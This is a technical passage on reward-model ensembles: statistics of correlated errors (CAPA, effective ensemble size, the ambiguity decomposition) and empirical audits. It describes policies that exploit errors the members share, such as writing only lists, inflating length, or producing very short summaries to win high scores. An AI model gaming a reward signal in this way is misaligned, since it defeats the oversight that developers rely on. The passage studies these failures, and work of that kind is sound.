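Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Two independent models with 90% accuracy have an expected agreement of 0.82, and two with 50% accuracy have 0.5. An observed agreement of 0.82 therefore gives an error consistency of 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals kappa.

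Goel and colleagues make two changes to error consistency to obtain chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). First, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement. This matters for multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The change makes no difference when models choose between two answers, because there is only one wrong choice.

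CAPA also uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. The observed agreement is the probability that both models would choose the same option if each drew one at random from its own distribution:

c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o).

The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(m − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The second term assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines c_obs and c_exp in the same way as error consistency. A value of 0 means that the models agree as much as independent models would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

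CAPA can be misleading when reward models are uncertain. Suppose two identical members give the better answer a probability of 0.7 on every pair. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is 0 even though the members are the same model. This happens because CAPA treats their probabilities as if each member drew its choice separately. Preference data are noisy, so reward models often give probabilities well short of certainty, and CAPA could make them look more independent than they are. Goel and colleagues allow a version that gives the chosen option probability 1, which avoids this problem. With two options, this version is identical to error consistency.

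"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" reports that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. The study used published answers from 130 models on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. It then averaged each model's similarity (CAPA) with models in the same group from other developers, to limit the influence of copies and close relatives. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These models date from 2025 or earlier and answered questions instead of scoring answers. Still, the result suggests that choosing a stronger backbone may not make the errors of separate reward models more independent.

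### What can distort an error correlation

Uneven difficulty makes errors correlated even if the members share no bias. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points this out for repeated independent samples from one language model. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and each member is right with probability 0.9 on easy pairs and 0.5 on hard ones. The members decide independently on every pair, but their errors have a correlation of 0.19 over the whole set because failures cluster on the hard pairs. A majority vote of three members is then right 73.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if their errors were uncorrelated. But the correlation doesn't show that the members have learned the same mistaken preference, such as one for long answers.

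When errors are measured by size, a few extreme cases can also dominate the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates, such as guessing an order of magnitude. The ordinary correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, but questions with extremely large or small answers inflated it. Methods less sensitive to such cases gave 0.64 to 0.67. A garbled answer that all reward models score far too low could inflate the correlation between their errors in the same way.

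Wrong labels can make the members' errors look more alike than they are. In the second ensemble of the table above, all three members are right on pair 10. If the label for that pair were wrong, all three would appear to get it wrong, and their error correlation would rise from −0.43 to −0.25. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for graded scores, where independent noise in the measure of true quality looks exactly like an error that all members share but doesn't change how much the members disagree.

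### How spread relates to the error of the mean

For averaged scores, there is an exact relation between diversity and accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that predict numbers. Let q be the true quality of an answer, on the same scale as the scores. Each member's error splits into two parts:

rᵢ − q = (rᵢ − r̄) + (r̄ − q).

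Squaring both sides and averaging over the k members gives

(1/k) Σ(rᵢ − q)² = (1/k) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² + (r̄ − q)² + 2(r̄ − q) · (1/k) Σ(rᵢ − r̄).

The last term is zero because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(r̄ − q)² = (1/k) Σ(rᵢ − q)² − (1/k) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average spread.

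Jeffares and colleagues use a relation of the same form for training losses. The spread here is the variance computed by dividing by k, and Krogh and Vedelsby call it the ambiguity.

More spread between members' scores improves their mean only if the members' average squared error rises by less than the spread does. Suppose an answer with a true quality of 2 gets the scores 4, 2.5 and 0.4. The mean is 2.3, the members' average squared error is 2.27 and the spread is 2.18. The difference, 0.09, is the squared error of the mean. If the first score rises by one point and the last falls by one, to 5 and −0.6, the spread rises to 5.25, but the average squared error rises by the same amount, to 5.34. The mean and its squared error therefore stay the same.

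Krogh and Vedelsby state this condition, and one of their experiments shows how hard it can be to satisfy. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples. Withholding a different set of 40 examples from each network should have increased the spread, but it also left each network with less data. The ensemble's error was about the same as when no examples were withheld, though in other versions of the experiment it was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Training adapters on separate shards of preference data involves the same trade-off.

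The decomposition also shows that the members' average squared error cannot be smaller than their spread. A large spread therefore means the members have large errors on average, although their mean may be right. A small spread doesn't show that the errors are small, because it sets only a low minimum for the average squared error.

### Spread is not the same as independence

Members' scores can be widely spread even when their errors are correlated. Suppose three members overrate one answer by 1, 2 and 3 points and underrate another by the same amounts. Their scores are spread out on both answers, but their errors are perfectly correlated. The mean is 2 points too high on the first answer and 2 points too low on the second, because all three members err in the same direction on each answer and their errors don't cancel. Small, independent errors would produce less spread, but averaging would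 reduce them.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, makes this distinction in a study of forecasting. Fifteen language models gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Douven trained a logistic regression on 160 older questions to combine the forecasts, then tested it on 94 questions that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. The regression's average squared error was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean of the forecasts.

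Douven then compared the size of each model's weight, ignoring sign, with how strongly its squared errors correlated with those of the other 14 models. Models with less correlated errors tended to have larger weights (rank correlation 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost unrelated to weight size (−0.08). He concludes that the regression benefited from different error patterns, not from picking the best forecasters. He also warns against using the ambiguity decomposition to argue that spread causes accuracy, because one can't change the spread while holding both error terms fixed. In forecasting data he cites, groups with more spread had larger errors.

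The distinction doesn't depend on the data, but the evidence about the weights is weak. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.25, which is better than the plain mean and nearly as good as the regression. Part of the regression's improvement over the plain mean could therefore come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. The regression also beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions.

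### Which measures need true labels

| Measure | What it requires | True labels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between weight changes | Only the adapters | No |
| Standard deviation of centred scores | Several answers per prompt | No |
| Rank correlation within prompts | Several answers per prompt | No |
| Disagreement rate | Pairs of answers | No |
| Both-wrong rate, error correlation | Pairs in which the better answer is known | Yes |
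| Kappa, error consistency, CAPA | Pairs of answers and the members' accuracy | Yes, for the accuracy correction |
| Error terms of the ambiguity decomposition | True quality on the same scale as the scores | Yes |

The disagreement rate needs no labels here because each comparison has only two options. If two members choose differently, exactly one is right. With more than two options, they could choose differently and both be wrong.

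A developer can therefore estimate kappa with few labels, by measuring the disagreement rate on many unlabelled pairs and accuracy on a small labelled sample. If the members are about equally accurate, the result is close to their average error correlation. The disagreement rate and the accuracy must come from the same kind of answers. A disagreement rate of 0.13 gives a kappa of 0.68 if the members are right 70% of the time, but only 0.26 if they are right 90% of the time. If the developer measured accuracy on ordinary test data and disagreement on an optimised policy's answers, where reward models are usually less accurate, the members would seem more independent than they are.

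## What can disagreement between members not reveal?

An error that all members share doesn't show up as disagreement, because it moves every score by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab work out how much error remains after averaging the members' scores, how much disagreement to expect, and how far a search through many answers can exploit that error.

### Three parts of a score

They first put all members on a common scale. Member j's score for answer y to prompt x is then

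rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y).

Here q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is member j's offset for the prompt, and eⱼ is the member's error that changes from answer to answer. eⱼ averages zero over all the answers the policy might give to a prompt, because any constant part of the error is included in bⱼ.

Suppose a member scores every answer to a medical question two points too high, and also overrates long answers by half a point and underrates short ones by half a point. The two-point offset is the same for every answer, so only the half-point errors can change which answer scores highest.

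### What correlation does to the mean and to the spread

Take J members whose errors each have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the sum of J errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error ē:

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true quality is the same for all members, so it drops out of these distances. If the members also have the same offset for the prompt, only the errors remain, and

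expected disagreement = σ² − Var(ē) = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

This is the ambiguity decomposition from the previous section, averaged over answers. The members' disagreement and the squared error of their mean add up to σ², so any part of the members' error that doesn't appear as disagreement remains in the mean.

The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members whose mean would have the same error variance:

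effective size = σ² / Var(ē) = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With σ = 1, the formulas give:

| Members | ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| No limit | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |

Members of the second ensemble disagree less than half as much as members of the first, yet their mean has more than three times the error variance. Adding 45 members to the second ensemble barely reduces that variance, because the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ.

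The same ceiling appears in a calculation by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a paper on combining several models when an answer is chosen. They consider questions with two possible answers and assume that the models' evidence for the correct one follows a joint normal distribution. If all models are equally good, the accuracy of the best combination is

Φ( √( m / (s²(1 + η(m − 1))) ) ),

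where m is the number of models, η their correlation, s² the variance of each model's evidence around a mean of 1, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Apart from s², the fraction is the effective size. With s = 1, one model is right 84.1% of the time and five uncorrelated models 98.7%. At a correlation of 0.6, five models reach 88.7%, and no number of models gets past 90.2%.

The table keeps σ fixed, but a developer who sees only the scores doesn't know σ. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part shared by all members and an independent part with variance 0.4. Five such members have an expected disagreement of 0.32 whatever the shared part is. But the error variance of their mean is 0.08 if there is no shared part, 0.68 if the shared part has variance 0.6, and 5.08 if the shared part has variance 5.

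### Why the scores cannot expose a shared error

A short argument by Afrin and Shihab shows that the problem isn't specific to the standard deviation. Pick any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the possible answers to each prompt. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = rⱼ.

Every score is the same as before, although both the true quality and the shared error have changed. In this invented example, three members score a long and a short answer to the same prompt, and the policy gives either answer equally often:

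| | Long answer | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8 |
| True quality if the members have no shared error | 3 | 2 |
| True quality if they all favour length somewhat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| True quality if they all favour length strongly | 2 | 3 |

The same scores, and so the same disagreement, are consistent with the long answer being better, equally good or worse. A different statistic, such as a correlation or a rank, doesn't help, because it is computed from the same scores. Scoring more answers or adding more members with the same bias doesn't help either. Once the offsets are removed, the differences eᵢ − eⱼ between the members' errors can be calculated from the scores, but h cancels in these differences.

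In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) removed part of the error that six language models shared, and their disagreement stayed the same. The models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people choosing each option with real survey results, then calculated the models' average error for each option in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. The average absolute error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction didn't affect disagreement because it moved every model's estimate by the same amount. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the error to 0.246, so the improvement came from a real shared bias.

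Disagreement still gave some indication of which estimates were wrong in this experiment. It was higher for an estimate that missed the survey result by more than ten percentage points than for an acceptable one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For differences between two countries, the figure was 87%. Zerhoudi attributes this to the part of the shared error that is the same in both countries, which cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Comparing scores for two answers to one prompt likewise removes an offset common to both scores, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers that the members share.

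The formulas describe averages over many answers, so disagreement and shared error could still be linked on individual answers. For example, members might disagree more on unfamiliar answers and also share larger errors on them. Disagreement would then be an indirect sign of shared error, but establishing this link requires comparing scores with true quality.

When disagreement between members is not linked to their error, penalising it can make a shared error more harmful. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 2 and receives scores of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8, while answer B has a true quality of 1 and receives 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. B's mean score is 0.1 points higher than A's. Under the conservative score with β = 0.5, B's lead grows to 0.45 points because the members agree more closely on B, which they all overrate.

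### Assumptions and outside checks

Developers can separate quality from shared error without labels if they assume something about one of them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of language models that grade answers. The method identifies patterns common to all the judges' scores. For continuous scores, it assumes that the strongest pattern is quality and that weaker ones are shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. If length influenced the scores more than quality did, the method would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption is doubtful.

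Calibration is another possible assumption. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that two members of a calibrated ensemble disagree, on average, as often as a member is wrong. If 80% of the members choose answer A in each of a group of comparisons, calibration means that A is better in 80% of those comparisons. Two random members then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and a random member is wrong equally often. But if the members choose A only because it is longer, and A is better in just half of the comparisons, they still disagree 32% of the time while a random member is wrong 50% of the time. Checking calibration again requires labels.

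Without such an assumption, the developer needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, a program that checks answers, or a reward model that isn't a member. Noise in this measure looks like an error that all members share. If the measure gives q + η instead of q, each member's measured error is eⱼ − η, with the same η for every member. Five members with independent errors of variance 1, compared with a measure whose noise also has variance 1, would appear to have errors of variance 2 and covariance 1. Their error correlation would appear to be 0.5 instead of 0, and their effective size 1.67 instead of 5.

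Noise in a check inflates the estimated error variance, but a developer can correct for this by using two checks whose noise is independent. The developer measures each error against both checks, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The noise averages out of the covariance, which leaves an estimate of the error variance. Afrin and Shihab simulated four members with an error correlation of 0.5, whose mean had an error variance of 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 using one check with noise variance 1, and 0.623 using two checks.

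The noise in the outside check must also be independent of the members' errors. If the check favours long answers as much as the members do, subtracting it from their scores cancels the bias and makes the members look more independent than they are. A reward model trained on similar preferences is therefore a risky check.

Finding two good checks may be hard for open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, both outside the ensemble. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can't both have been good measures of quality on the latter.

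Guaranteeing an upper limit on the error takes far more data than estimating the error. Afrin and Shihab derive such a limit for scores within a fixed range and apply it to 80 pairs of answers to GSM8K problems. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for chance was about 0.61, so the limit added no information beyond what the range of the scores already implied. They calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

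### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-n tends to pick answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. For a search through K answers, Afrin and Shihab bound the average amount by which the selected answer is overrated. Apart from the average offset, it is at most

√(2v log K),

where v limits the spread of the mean error. The proof requires the mean error to be sub-Gaussian, which means that, for every number λ,

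E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

This makes large errors about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v, or rarer. The exponential of the largest of K errors can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials, and therefore, for any positive λ,

E[largest error] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) minimizes the right side and gives the bound, which holds even if the K errors are not independent.

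For normal errors, v is the variance of the mean error. With 16 answers, the bound is 1.05 for the five independent members from the first table and 1.94 for the five with a correlation of 0.6. The bound for the independent members would reach 1.94 only with about 12,400 answers, so the correlation raises the bound as much as searching nearly 800 times as many answers would.

The bound is a ceiling, and typical overrating can be much lower. The following calculation is for illustration and assumes that quality and mean error are independent and normal, with a quality variance of 1 and an average quality of 0:

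| Best of 16 answers, five members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on overrating | 1.05 | 1.94 |
| Average overrating of the selected answer | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Average quality of the selected answer | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| Average quality of the best answer | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound of 2√(2v log K) on the quality lost by not selecting the best answer. In this example the bound is 2.11 and 3.88, and both values exceed the 1.77 by which the best of 16 answers beats an average one. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the selected answer is better than a random one, although here it clearly is.

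In this example, drawing more answers always raises the average quality of the selected one, so the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where quality eventually falls, can't occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising quality if errors are independent of quality, extreme errors are rare enough, and quality has no upper limit. If errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, but quality does not, the selected answers end up no better than average. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of two older reward models, but they think errors and quality are probably not independent in practice.

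An accurate estimate of the variance doesn't rule out extreme errors. Suppose all members overrate one answer in a thousand by 20 points and make no other errors. The variance of the mean error is about 0.4, and using this as v gives a bound of 2.4 on the average largest error among 1,000 answers. But 1,000 answers have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer, so the largest error actually averages about 12.6. The theorem holds for these errors only if v is far larger than their variance.

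Heavier tails also mean that the largest error can grow faster as more answers are searched. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, the expected maximum of n errors grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means heavier tails and sub-Gaussian errors have θ = 2. Going from 16 to 256 answers doubles log n, which multiplies the bound by about 1.4 for θ = 2, by 2 for θ = 1 and by 4 for θ = 0.5.

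Correlations between pairs of members also don't determine how often all members fail together. Suppose three members are each wrong on half of all comparisons, with no correlation between any two. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on 25% of comparisons. If it is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, they never all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 language models it tested failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

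The bound's assumptions are harder to meet in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because reinforcement learning changes the answers being scored. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches in which earlier scores influence later answers. The extension requires that each new answer's error, given everything that came before, still average zero and satisfy the same tail condition. A policy that learns to exploit the members breaks this requirement. If all members overrate lists by two points and the policy learns to write only lists, every new answer is overrated by two points before any selection takes place, and the members may still agree on its score.

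### What happened with real reward models

The most informative audit by Afrin and Shihab used five reward models: three based on DeBERTa, one on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and one on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. A program checked the answers, so measuring their quality didn't depend on another reward model. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible ensembles on 120 of the problems and used the rest to set up the scoring rules.

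Averaging all five scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it also reduced overrating. But it selected a correct answer for only 12 of the 120 problems, although 44 had at least one correct answer among their 32 answers.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain mean with five other rules, including the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, weights based on the error covariances, and CARE. None was clearly better than the mean. The best of the five solved 13 problems, the mean 12, CARE 11, and the best single reward model 9. With so few correct answers to find, the audit could have missed a moderate advantage for any of these rules.

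A separate audit estimated the effective size using 200 test prompts and answers from two small language models. Four of the reward models together had an effective size of 1.56 on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's. By the formula, these correspond to error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56. At either correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for language models used as judges, nine of which had an effective size of 2.18.

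The estimates of about 1.5 could be too low or too high, because Afrin and Shihab used another reward model to measure true quality. Noise in that model would make the effective size look too small, while any bias it shares with the four models would make the effective size look too large.

Pairs of DeBERTa reward models had an effective size of 1.09 to 1.16, hardly more than a single model. The audit included no pairs from different families, so it can't show whether sharing an architecture lowered the effective size. Both audits tested separate models, not adapters on a shared backbone.

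## Do members make independent errors in practice?

Members' errors are probably not independent, but no published study appears to train several adapter reward models on one backbone and report how strongly their errors correlate. The indirect evidence comes mostly from adapters for a different task, fully fine-tuned reward models that share a pretrained starting point, and language models used as judges.

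### The closest measurement with adapters

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compares the errors of nine hallucination-detection adapters trained on a compressed 7-billion-parameter backbone. The nine came from three random seeds for each of three training sets, which had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The smaller sets were contained in the larger ones. Adapters with the same training set differed only in their starting values, data order, dropout and other random choices.

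The developers measured overlap between two adapters as the number of test items both get wrong, divided by the number at least one gets wrong. The overlap averaged 0.60 for pairs trained on the same set and 0.57 for other pairs. The published figures imply that each adapter failed on about 40 of roughly 1,000 test items. At an overlap of 0.60, two such adapters share about 30 errors, which gives an error correlation of about 0.74. If their errors were independent, they would share one or two. All nine adapters missed the same 18 items.

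Under Afrin and Shihab's effective-size formula, an ensemble of members whose errors have a correlation of 0.74 is equivalent to at most 1.35 independent members, however many it contains. Reward models' errors might be less correlated, since many comparisons between answers are close calls that random differences can tip either way. Some of the 18 items may also have wrong labels, or be too hard for any model of this size. The experiment included no separately pretrained models, so it can't show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a backbone.

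### Ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model

The earliest evidence on reward models is discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) built ensembles from language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Every member started from the same pretrained weights but had its own randomly initialized final layer. For each member, every comparison was also randomly weighted 0 or 2, so the member learned from about half of the data. Training changed all the weights, which gives members more freedom to diverge than training only adapters does.

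Gleave and Irving first tried active learning, in which the ensemble's predictions are used to choose which comparisons people should label, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the program drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and picked the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most, until it had 4,096 labels. Over five training runs, neither this rule nor two others did better than random selection. This rule should have done better if disagreement shows where the ensemble has most to learn.

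The selection rule could have been at fault, so they also tested whether disagreement tracked error. They trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. They could then calculate how far the ensemble's probability was from the oracle's for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ensemble's average probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated against human labels, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that disagreement is informative about error.

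Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but a weak link between disagreement and error doesn't prove this. Suppose the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance for every comparison. The spread of their scores then carries no information about the error of their mean, even though averaging reduces error as much as independence allows. Spread can predict error only if the variance is higher for some comparisons than for others.

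They also suggest that thousands of members might give adequate uncertainty estimates, but this seems doubtful. With normally distributed scores, the variance estimated from three members is typically off by 100%, while the estimate from 42 members is off by 22%. The correlation of 0.36 is therefore already based on a fairly accurate estimate of the ensemble's spread, and adding members would mostly reduce noise that is no longer the main problem.

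### Separate fine-tuning compared with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five differed in their random starting weights and in which part of the same text collection they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, producing the 25 reward models mentioned earlier. Some pairs of reward models therefore share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning, while others differ in both.

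The 25 models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data, as mentioned earlier, with an average accuracy at the largest size of 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for dialogue. They differed more when they had to choose among many answers. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same answer out of 16, where chance would give 6%. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published scores:

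| Task and model size | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Error correlation, same pretraining (at least) | Effective size of five such members (at most) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 220M | 70% | 45% | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Summaries, 770M | 65% | 39% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Summaries, 3B | 57% | 40% | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 62% | 41% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Dialogue, 770M | 58% | 41% | 0.52 | 1.6 |
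| Dialogue, 3B | 55% | 44% | 0.41 | 1.9 |

When a 3-billion-parameter model picks the best of 64 summaries, it gives its choice an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining give that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining give it 2.35. The first model's score is therefore 0.53 points higher than the score from models with different pretraining, and models with the same pretraining share 0.28 points of that excess, or 53%.

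To turn this into a correlation, split each score into a part c that all 25 models share, a part b that comes from the pretraining seed, and a part f that comes from the fine-tuning seed. If the parts are independent and roughly normal, with variances V_c, V_b and V_f, then selecting a high-scoring answer raises the three average scores in proportion to

V_c + V_b + V_f (the choosing model)

V_c + V_b (same pretraining)

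V_c (different pretraining).

The 53% is then V_b / (V_b + V_f). This is the error correlation between two models with the same pretraining if c is entirely true quality. If c also contains errors that all 25 models share, the real correlation is higher. If the simple model is roughly right, the estimate suggests that five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are worth fewer than two independent ones.

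On both tasks, the correlation falls as model size increases. The gap between the two kinds of pairs persists at larger sizes, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, but for dialogue it shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11. Results from three sizes of an old architecture can't show whether the trend holds for current backbones.

These differences affected the quality of the selected answers. The researchers compared single reward models with ensembles of five whose members had either the same pretraining seed or different ones. They used a larger reward model, with 11 billion parameters, to compare each selected answer with an ordinary one. When 3-billion-parameter models selected the best of 64 summaries, the selected summary won 85.3% of comparisons for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. For dialogue, with the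 best of 32 answers, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Ensembles with shared pretraining thus achieved about two fifths of the improvement that separate pretraining gave over a single model on summaries, and about two thirds on dialogue.

In reinforcement learning, the contrast was largest when the KL penalty λ was small and the policy could move far from its starting point. The table gives the larger reward model's average score for the final policy, using the mean of each ensemble:

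| Task and model size | λ | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

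For summaries with 770-million-parameter models, weakening the penalty worsened the policies trained against a single reward model or an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, but improved the policy trained against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. With the smallest dialogue models, all three policies got worse, but the one trained against the separately pretrained ensemble declined less. With the largest summary models, separate pretraining had almost no advantage, which fits the lower error correlation at that size.

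The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, to repeat the comparison for the largest models. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more overoptimisation. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did significantly better than those with shared pretraining for summaries, but not for dialogue.

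### Faults that survived separate pretraining

Even when ensemble members were pretrained separately, they rewarded some of the same faults. Besides the list-writing habit in dialogue, the researchers found four others, including two in summarization. Training about doubled both the length of summaries and the length of the longest sequence copied from the original post. People preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

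On a third task, the reward measured whether a summary was consistent with its source. Policies learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Every ensemble member gave these summaries high scores. Ensembles barely helped, and it made little difference whether the members shared their pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to how the members extrapolate. An optimised policy can produce answers very different from the answers that people compared to train the members. The members can then all extrapolate the same pattern incorrectly and give these new answers high scores.

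### How well the comparison fits adapters

An adapter ensemble resembles the ensembles with shared pretraining because its members start from the same pretrained weights and usually learn from the same comparisons. Adapters could make the members' errors even more correlated, as Zhai and colleagues suspected. An adapter can change each weight matrix only along a few directions, and in Zhang and colleagues' method the members share a phase of reward training as well as pretraining.

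However, adapters may not always be less diverse than fully fine-tuned members. In the crop-image experiments of *ST-LoRA*, adapters disagreed more than full models by one measure when training used a learning-rate schedule and altered images. Mühlematter and colleagues also made the adapters' weights differ more by drawing their starting values from a wider distribution. But neither result shows that reward models would make more independent errors.

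Developers can also train each adapter on different preference data, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used the same data for every fine-tuning seed. An adapter ensemble trained on disjoint shards might therefore do better than their results suggest. Separate pretraining seeds provide only moderate diversity, since all five models shared an architecture and a pretraining text collection. Backbones from different developers could differ more.

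### Language models from different developers

Large surveys of language models suggest that using models from different developers has only limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random wrong choices would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

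On the first leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they had different architectures and developers. These figures don't transfer directly to reward models that compare two answers, because there is only one wrong choice. The measure also doesn't account for how often both models are wrong.

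A third dataset is closer to what reward models do. Twenty language models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Kim and colleagues took the difference between each model's ratings and human ratings, then correlated these differences across models. In their regression, the baseline correlation for two models from different companies was 0.65. Noise in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation.

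Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reduced that problem by using questions that 100 people had answered. The nine judges came from seven model families and decided whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the effective size of 2.18 mentioned earlier. Kohli then shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. This left a correlation of 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. This test might still miss questions that are easy for people but hard for language models.

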